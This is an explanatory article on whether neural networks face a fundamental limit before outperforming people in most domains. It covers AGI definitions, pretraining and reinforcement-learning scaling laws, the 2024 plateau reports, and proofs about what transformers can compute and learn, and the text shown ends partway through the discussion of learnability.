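# Will neural networks reach a fundamental limit before they outperform people in most domains?

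## What is being forecast, and what would count as a fundamental limit?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strength of each connection until the program does its task well. Neural networks sort photographs, steer driverless cars and power large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have improved greatly since 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto built one that could identify basic objects in pictures. Much of the improvement has come from scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model).

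Some researchers forecast from this record that neural networks will keep improving until they outperform people in most domains. Sceptics expect a fundamental limit, often called a "wall", which is a level of performance that neural networks cannot pass however much data, compute or engineering anyone adds. Some of their disagreement comes from both sides using "outperform" and "wall" loosely.

### How developers train a neural network

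Each unit in a network multiplies its input numbers by the strengths of the connections they arrived along, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. The connection strengths are the model's parameters. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

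At first the parameters are random and the output is nonsense. In each round of training, the program gives an answer, a formula scores how wrong it was, and a method called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. Every parameter then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to MIT Technology Review, Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with more than two or three layers, but it took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to use the discovery well.

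A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet and many books. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. At first, the scores came mostly from people rating the answers. Developers now also use tasks with clear correct answers that software can check, such as programming problems and proofs. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. The model's parameters stay fixed after training.

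Developers can still get better answers from a finished model by using more inference compute, which lets it work longer on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI, notes that several developers have adopted this approach. Because extra compute can be used at several stages, evidence that it no longer helps at one of them would not show that progress as a whole had stopped.

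### The forecast and its three claims

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the boldest forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it cannot be more than a few years before "AI is better than humans at essentially everything". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes this sentence with its caveat that continued progress at this rate is "not certain", though a decade-long record supports it. Hinton reasoned the same way in 2023, when he compared AI with its state five years earlier and told the New York Times, "Take the difference and propagate it forwards" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

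This argument contains three claims that need different evidence: the trend will continue, no limit will intervene, and the trend leads to broad superiority over people.

To show that the trend will continue, a forecaster needs performance measured in the same way over many years, on tests that still have hard questions left. The forecaster also needs reason to think that the causes of past gains will keep growing, because even a long, steady trend is weak evidence if the funding that drove it is about to run out.

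It is harder to establish that there is no limit, because a limit that nobody has reached may not show up in the data. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. After a decade of attempts, that lack of evidence counts somewhat against a limit, but a theory of where the limit lies would be stronger evidence, as would results above a level that sceptics had declared out of reach. The height of the limit also matters, because one far above the best human experts would not stop neural networks from outperforming people in most domains.

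Showing that neural networks broadly outperform people requires direct comparisons with skilled people across many kinds of work. Amodei claims similar rates of improvement in coding, biology, finance and physics, and the forecast depends heavily on that breadth. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of mental abilities to test, finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. There is also reason to expect uneven progress, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clear right move. Rapid improvement in programming may therefore be weak evidence of progress in open-ended work.

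### What counts as outperforming people

Many writers call the end point artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. Four published definitions show the spread.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines ascending levels of AGI, of which "Competent AGI" best matches many older ideas of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests of human intelligence into a score from 0% to 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes the definition the institute gives to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

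| Definition | Whom must AI match or beat? | At what? | Physical work? | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Not ruled out | Cheaper than people |
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | No | None |
| AGI Score of 100% | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No | None |
| AGI in the LEAP survey | The 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | At most five times the cost of human labour |

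HLMI requires the most breadth, since a single task that people still did better would rule it out. The one exception is work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate people. The levels above Competent AGI are Expert (the 90th percentile), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A system's level depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme classifies breadth only as "narrow" or "general". This is a weakness for a forecast about "most domains", because the scheme doesn't distinguish a system that outperforms people in a third of all domains from one that does so in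 two thirds.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. This is a problem for intermediate scores, since a model with no lasting memory could still reach 90%, but not for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not predict the automation of jobs.

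The LEAP definition is closer to the labour market, but its wording varies. A footnote to the same article describes the question as being about beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

Such differences can move a forecast by decades. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the results of AI Impacts' most recent survey, conducted in December 2024. Researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but when asked about machines taking over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. Instead they are 56 years apart, almost three times the shift in the HLMI date between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

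Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years in the 2023 survey and do not know what causes it. Respondents may have pictured physical labour when they thought about occupations, or they may have considered adoption, although they were told to consider only feasibility. They also answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all jobs, and thinking about examples may have made them more cautious.

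The same term can refer to different end points. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a group of forecasters whose median date for HLMI was 2030, and takes the term to cover every task, "seemingly including robotics". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, apparently about the same group, defines HLMI as superiority at every *cognitive* task. Under a looser definition, some researchers think the end point has already been reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 22.3% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already exists.

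The forecast's phrase "outperform people in most domains" is closest to Competent AGI, which means doing most kinds of cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. That is a much less demanding standard than HLMI, so a survey date for HLMI is probably too late as an estimate of when neural networks would outperform people in most domains.

### Four ways in which progress could stop

Three shapes of curve come up often in this debate. One is exponential growth, which adds the same percentage in every period, so a quantity that doubles each year is about a thousand times larger after ten years.

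In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute removed a fifth of a model's errors. Halving the errors would take a little over a thousand times the compute, and halving them again would take another thousandfold increase. The errors would keep falling, but each halving would take far more compute than the one before.

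A logistic curve is shaped like an S. It starts out almost exactly like exponential growth, slows from about halfway up and flattens beneath a ceiling. One can therefore hardly distinguish it from an exponential using early data alone.

If compute grows exponentially over time and errors follow a power law in compute, errors fall by a constant percentage each year. A graph of errors over time then shows steady progress, but all of that progress depends on compute continuing to grow exponentially.

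Progress could stall because of a fundamental limit, diminishing returns, a shortage of inputs or a decision to slow down. Any of these can produce the same flattening curve on a graph of performance against time. Telling them apart also requires plotting performance against compute and looking at what happened to the inputs.

If neural networks reached a fundamental limit, their performance would level off, roughly like the top of a logistic curve, and stay flat while compute, data and methods all kept improving. Networks of different designs, from different developers, would level off at about the same point. That point would also have to be below the test's maximum score. Otherwise the more likely explanation would be saturation, where top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer measures progress.

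Diminishing returns would look like the power law, where more compute still improves results on every test with room left, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. No level of performance is out of reach in principle, though some may be in practice. That practical limit matters a great deal to investors but is less relevant to the question of what neural networks can do.

If inputs ran short, compute or data would grow more slowly and performance would improve more slowly over time, but the relation between compute and performance would stay the same. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the past decade with half as much of each input. The respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, though they thought every input mattered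 substantially. These answers are rough, because so many people chose 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

A decision to slow down would cause a break in progress at a known date, with money and chips available but unused, or with strong models that developers keep unreleased. If models were kept unreleased, public test results could stall while the best systems inside the companies improved. Such a decision has some support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% thought that the development of the most advanced systems should slow down.

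Diminishing returns could lead to another kind of stall, a shortage of inputs, if slower progress caused a financial crash. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the present pace. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, quotes him on the danger of such a crash if advances slow.

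Bengio also speaks of "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but he describes an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution. That would only delay progress, and he thinks even a delay is unlikely.

Many of the limits cited in this debate are also narrower than a fundamental limit. For example, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only an input layer and an output layer could perform only the most basic functions, and most researchers gave up on neural networks. The proof was correct, but it applied only to two-layer networks, and backpropagation later made deeper ones trainable.

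Today's best-known sceptics mostly doubt a particular design or training method. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that scaling LLMs will not reach human-level AI. His alternative is also a neural network, but it predicts compressed summaries of what happens in the world instead of individual words or pixels. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, has founded a company to build systems that learn from trial and error without imitating human data, and these would also be neural networks. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Even if they are all right about current methods, other kinds of neural networks could still outperform people in most domains.

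Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, comes closer to the strict claim. He told the publication Transformer that LLMs are like a very dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has small holes. He thinks truly new ideas are among the things that slip through. He would still keep the language model, but combine it with a symbolic procedure that manipulates explicit concepts.

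## Do the scaling laws contain a ceiling?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, amount of training data and training compute. A fundamental limit on neural networks might show up in these formulas, because they describe how error falls over many orders of magnitude of compute. The best-known one includes a level of error that no model can get below, but that level reflects how unpredictable text is and puts no clear bound on how capable a network can become.

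### Kaplan's power laws and an early ceiling

In pretraining, a language model reads text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

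Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss changes with scale. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers (the network design behind today's LLMs) ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as nothing else was the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute by a little over 3%. Whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made hardly any difference.

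Under a pure power law, enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they looked for the point where their trends would have to break. Their recipe put most extra compute into a larger model, so the training data grew slowly. At nearly 10²⁴ operations, the loss they predicted from compute dropped below the lowest loss their formulas allowed with so little data, so at least one of the formulas had to fail by then. They conjectured that transformer language models would reach their best possible performance around that point, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

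The clash came from the slow growth in data, and it largely disappeared when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found a better way to split compute between model size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 each for ten times the compute. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens.

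They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate as a run goes on. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. On a large range of tests, Chinchilla beat both Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters.

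Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), more than 20 times the amount at which Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured a ceiling. The conjectured ceiling was specific to one training recipe.

### What the irreducible term means

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor built in:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants the team fitted to its results.

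- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a network of finite size. A sets how large this loss is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a finite number of steps on a finite amount of text. B sets how large it is, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as the data grows.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

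In theory, E equals the entropy of natural text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would have. If a letter begins "My sister's name is", the next word could be any of thousands of names, and even an ideal predictor can only give each name the right probability.

A model whose loss reached E would have learned every regularity that helps predict how a text continues, including the mathematics that helps predict the next line of a proof. Pretraining could teach it nothing more, but it would be extremely capable, perhaps far more so than any person.

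Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. This would raise the measured loss by a constant amount without making the model any less able. The more meaningful measure is therefore the gap between the total loss and the loss due to noise, and they suggested that even a small decrease in that gap might bring a significant gain in quality.

E also applies only to predicting a given kind of text. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting what people write.

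None of this rules out a fundamental limit for neural networks. A model's loss might approach E while the model still lacked some ability that leaves little trace in text, but nobody could infer such a limit from this formula.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the term for network size is about 0.08 and the term for data is about 0.16. Adding E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

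Suppose a developer uses ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between the network and the data, so that each grows by a factor of about 3.2. The predicted loss falls by less than 4%, to 1.865. Another tenfold increase in compute would bring it to about 1.81. The predicted gains shrink with each increase but never stop.

Hoffmann's published constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs, fitted the formula again, and got noticeably different results. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The published constants had also been rounded, which matters a great deal when the exponent applies to a number in the hundreds of billions.

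| | Hoffmann's constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla's avoidable loss (size and data terms) | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Total loss with ten times the compute | 1.865 | 1.921 |

The correction supports the main practical finding because it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. But it also moved the estimate of the floor, E, by about 0.13, more than the gain from ten times the compute on either set of constants. Researchers have only inferred the floor from models whose losses were all around 2 or higher, and the estimate depends on how they fit the curve.

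### Why a lower loss does not translate simply into abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and many tokens in ordinary text depend mainly on grammar, style and topic. A model that learns to get the final number in a calculation right predicts only a few tokens better, so its average loss hardly changes even though it may have become much more useful.

Small improvements in accuracy per step can also produce large improvements on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every step must be right. A model that gets 99% of steps right would finish about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right would finish about 90%.

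Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely a model's loss is tied to its test performance. Hoffmann's formula puts Gopher's loss at about 1.99, only 3% higher than Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Nor could anyone have predicted from the loss alone how much the difference would vary by subject. Chinchilla scored 46.1% in college physics, compared with Gopher's 34.3%, but 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%.

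In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to check whether a falling loss would improve performance on useful tasks. Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have built on this gap. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he repeats his 2022 objection that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. If he is right, the loss could keep falling as predicted without some abilities ever appearing. But by the same reasoning, a loss near its floor would not show that abilities had stopped improving.

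### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the Forethought essay, grants that the scaling laws have been impressively smooth, but objects that they show loss falling terribly slowly as compute grows. In Kaplan's results, loss scales as compute to the power of −0.05. The compute required therefore rises as the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers have managed one such halving, that the next would take a million times more compute, and that with another after that "probably it's game over".

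Ord also points out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each marked a clear advance, but each step took about 70 times as much compute as the last. Algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year, but Ord replies that this lowers the whole curve of compute against performance without making it less steep.

His arithmetic is right, but much of the figure's size comes from his choice of what to halve. Total loss includes the floor, E, and half of Chinchilla's total loss would be below E, so no amount of compute could reach it. Halving only the avoidable loss from Chinchilla's level takes about 100 times the compute on Hoffmann's constants and about 50 times on the corrected ones. Those are still large increases, but they are far smaller than a millionfold.

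Ord also points out that Hoffmann's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight power law, and he takes this as a sign of even worse returns. But a constant floor in the loss would produce that kind of bend even if the avoidable loss kept falling exactly as a power law.

He explains why Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, found these laws so exciting. Spending could still grow a lot, and the possible benefits were large enough to justify very high costs. Small improvements in loss might also bring large improvements in revenue. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) adds that the practical burden of scaling depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent. It treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work, so the same law can hold while the cost of doing that work falls.

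In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker compares small and large models to argue that size has become a poor guide to performance. Chinchilla, which outperformed a model more than seven times its size, is an early example. Such comparisons are strong evidence that developers can do better than simply building larger networks. They are weaker evidence against relying on compute, because a small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one. They are not evidence of a fundamental limit, since the small models improved through better methods.

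### The plateau reports of 2024 and the reception of GPT-5

*Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, from the newsletter Obsolete, collected several reports from November 2024 suggesting that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Reuters also reported that the big developers had run into delays and disappointing results as they tried to surpass GPT-4.

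The Information, a technology news site, reported on a model OpenAI was developing under the name Orion. According to employees, Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it might be no better at coding. OpenAI employees and researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality text, and said that training on AI-written text had made Orion resemble the older models.

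The investor Marc Andreessen also said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws are empirical observations, not laws of physics. By February 2025, Marcus had concluded that pure scaling had failed. He pointed to Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which still made basic mistakes despite having 15 times the compute of its predecessor.

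These reports are credible as accounts of disappointment, but they don't show that a scaling law had failed. They relied heavily on anonymous staff and gave no figures for loss. Obsolete notes that Sutskever also had a commercial interest, since his new company had much less money than its rivals.

The reports also didn't compare Orion with what the laws had predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on gwern.net, argues that this is the comparison that matters, because returns have always diminished and a problem would show up only as returns worse than the known power laws imply. GPT-4 was trained with about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a successor with a smaller increase would improve less even if the laws held.

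Meanwhile, developers had found other uses for compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's chart showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute.

In *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used this shift to argue against the idea of a wall. It compared AI to a car industry in which combustion engines are improving more slowly just as the first hybrids and electric cars come onto the market.

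GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 and revived talk of AI progress hitting a wall, but its measured results were better than that reception suggests. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reports that o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and science.

Later models continued the improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. This doesn't show that pretraining had recovered, because better reasoning methods could have produced the whole gain.

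### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does have a scaling formula with an explicit ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on training runs, mostly with mathematics problems whose answers software can check. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tracked the pass rate on them, meaning the share of attempts that got the right answer. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

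R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start of the curve. A is the ceiling, the pass rate a run would approach with unlimited compute. (A and B mean something different in Hoffmann's formula.) C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, a run makes 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. After that, more compute adds almost nothing, whereas in pretraining it keeps bringing small gains.

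Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half closely followed the curve's prediction.

But this ceiling applies to one model, trained on one set of problems with one method and tested on new problems of the same kind. The researchers found several ways to raise it. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer lifted A from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula that scores the model's attempts during training also raised the ceiling by a large margin, as did using more problems in each training step. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens, instead of 14,000, slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling still and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

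The evidence on whether better methods raise the ceiling is a little mixed. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model once the other improvements were in place. Perhaps several of the choices fix the same problem. If so, a developer who has made one of them cannot expect the same gain from the others. A larger model and longer answers still raised the ceiling when added to the full recipe.

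The shape of the curve also calls for caution, because every S-curve has a ceiling. The fit can estimate where a ceiling lies but can't establish that one exists. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the team chose an S-curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law. Still, 0.61 is far below the maximum, so the curve isn't flattening just because the pass rate is nearing 100%. The strongest reason not to call 0.61 a fundamental limit is that different models and methods level off at different pass rates.

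### The cost of more reinforcement learning and inference

Even if developers can raise a ceiling, doing so may be too expensive. Ord compared the two halves of OpenAI's chart for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute improved accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement learning compute improved it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain that inference gets from 100 times.

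Developers could do this at first without greatly increasing total compute because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's own chart suggested that it had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which he considers infeasible.

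That leaves inference compute, but users have to pay for it every time they use the model, and on some tests accuracy levels off below 80% no matter how long the model runs.

Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument but thinks he overstates the compute burden. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its chart, so his estimate rests on slopes drawn through a few points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of an older method, though the experiments were much smaller in scale than the training of o1 or o3.

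Epoch AI also finds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Some of that decline may be misleading, because developers get much of it by training small models to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Even so, the decline weakens Ord's case more than the dispute over slopes does, since a high price matters less if it lasts only a year or two.

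Ord does not claim that neural networks face a fundamental limit. In a February 2026 forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he wrote that he was neutral on whether the pretraining laws would continue to hold. He thought new ways of using compute might keep replacing exhausted ones, so that long-run progress would be a stack of many S-curves, but he doubted that a replacement would always arrive in time. He expected the boost that scaling gives AI progress to shrink by about half, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

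## Are there abilities that neural networks cannot acquire?

A scaling law can't show whether a model would still lack some ability no matter how low its error fell. Some researchers have tried to prove that neural networks have such gaps. Others argue for these gaps by pointing to abilities that people have and current models lack.

Each proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for the systems people use. The limit it proves may also apply to people, in which case it can't stop neural networks from outperforming them.

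### Minsky and Papert's proof

The standard illustration of Minsky and Papert's 1969 result is a function called "exclusive or" (XOR). It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Suppose a single unit multiplies its two inputs by strengths w₁ and w₂, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t. It should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0, so t can't be negative. When only one input is 1, the total is that input's strength, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. More training or data can't help, because no strengths give the right output in every case.

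One extra layer solves the problem. One unit in the middle layer outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first.

Networks without a middle layer can't compute XOR, which people find easy, but this disadvantage doesn't extend to neural networks in general. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with enough units in one middle layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. However, the number of units needed may be impractically large, and training may not find the right connection strengths. Later proofs have therefore dealt with particular network designs or with what a system can learn from examples.

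### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers, today's main neural network design. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. If the number of digits used to store each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the text's length, then in one pass the network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input, using a number of components that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

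Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps. The task is to say where each cup ends up. Computer scientists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

In practice, this limit still allows very long sequences of swaps. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and thirty rounds of this would cover about a billion swaps. Some other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. For example, finding the output of an arbitrary logic circuit apparently requires working through it stage by stage.

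Transformers can get past the one-pass limit by writing down intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can record the order of the cups after every swap and needs to work out only one swap per pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) examines how much this helps. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, it helps slightly. A number proportional to the length is enough for the cups. According to the summary of the result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers with a polynomial number of steps (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length) can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the class P.

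A transformer with no cap on its number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of this typically have the transformer write the machine's state and memory as tokens and carry out the machine's steps one by one.

These results show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training will find them. There is some experimental evidence that it will. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that need many steps in sequence, and found that writing out the steps greatly improved the accuracy of networks with few layers.

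A "looped" transformer gets more sequential steps without writing them out, by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that, for deterministic computations, looping can do anything a chain of thought can do, in the same number of rounds.

The one-pass limit therefore doesn't apply to deployed reasoning models, which have written out long chains of thought since OpenAI's o1, but these extra steps take time. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers are limited because they are highly parallel, which also makes it practical to train them at a massive scale. They expect any massively scaled model, transformer or not, to face similar restrictions. Sequential steps get around these restrictions, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that researchers have begun to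 prove how many steps various problems require.

People face a similar constraint. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain recognises things in about half a second, and neurons are so slow that this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. For anything that takes more steps, people also have to think in stages, often with pen and paper.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

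The most ambitious proof concerns learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

They imagine an engineer who can collect as many perfect examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She must use them to produce a program of limited size that behaves appropriately slightly more often than random choice would. She may use any learning method, but it must finish in a feasible amount of time and have a reasonable chance of success.

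Van Rooij and colleagues show that a method for learning human-like behaviour would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Roughly, that problem is to tell whether a small program could reproduce a set of examples perfectly or whether no small program could do better than chance. Other researchers had already proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so learning human-like behaviour must be NP-hard too. Almost all computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a feasible time.

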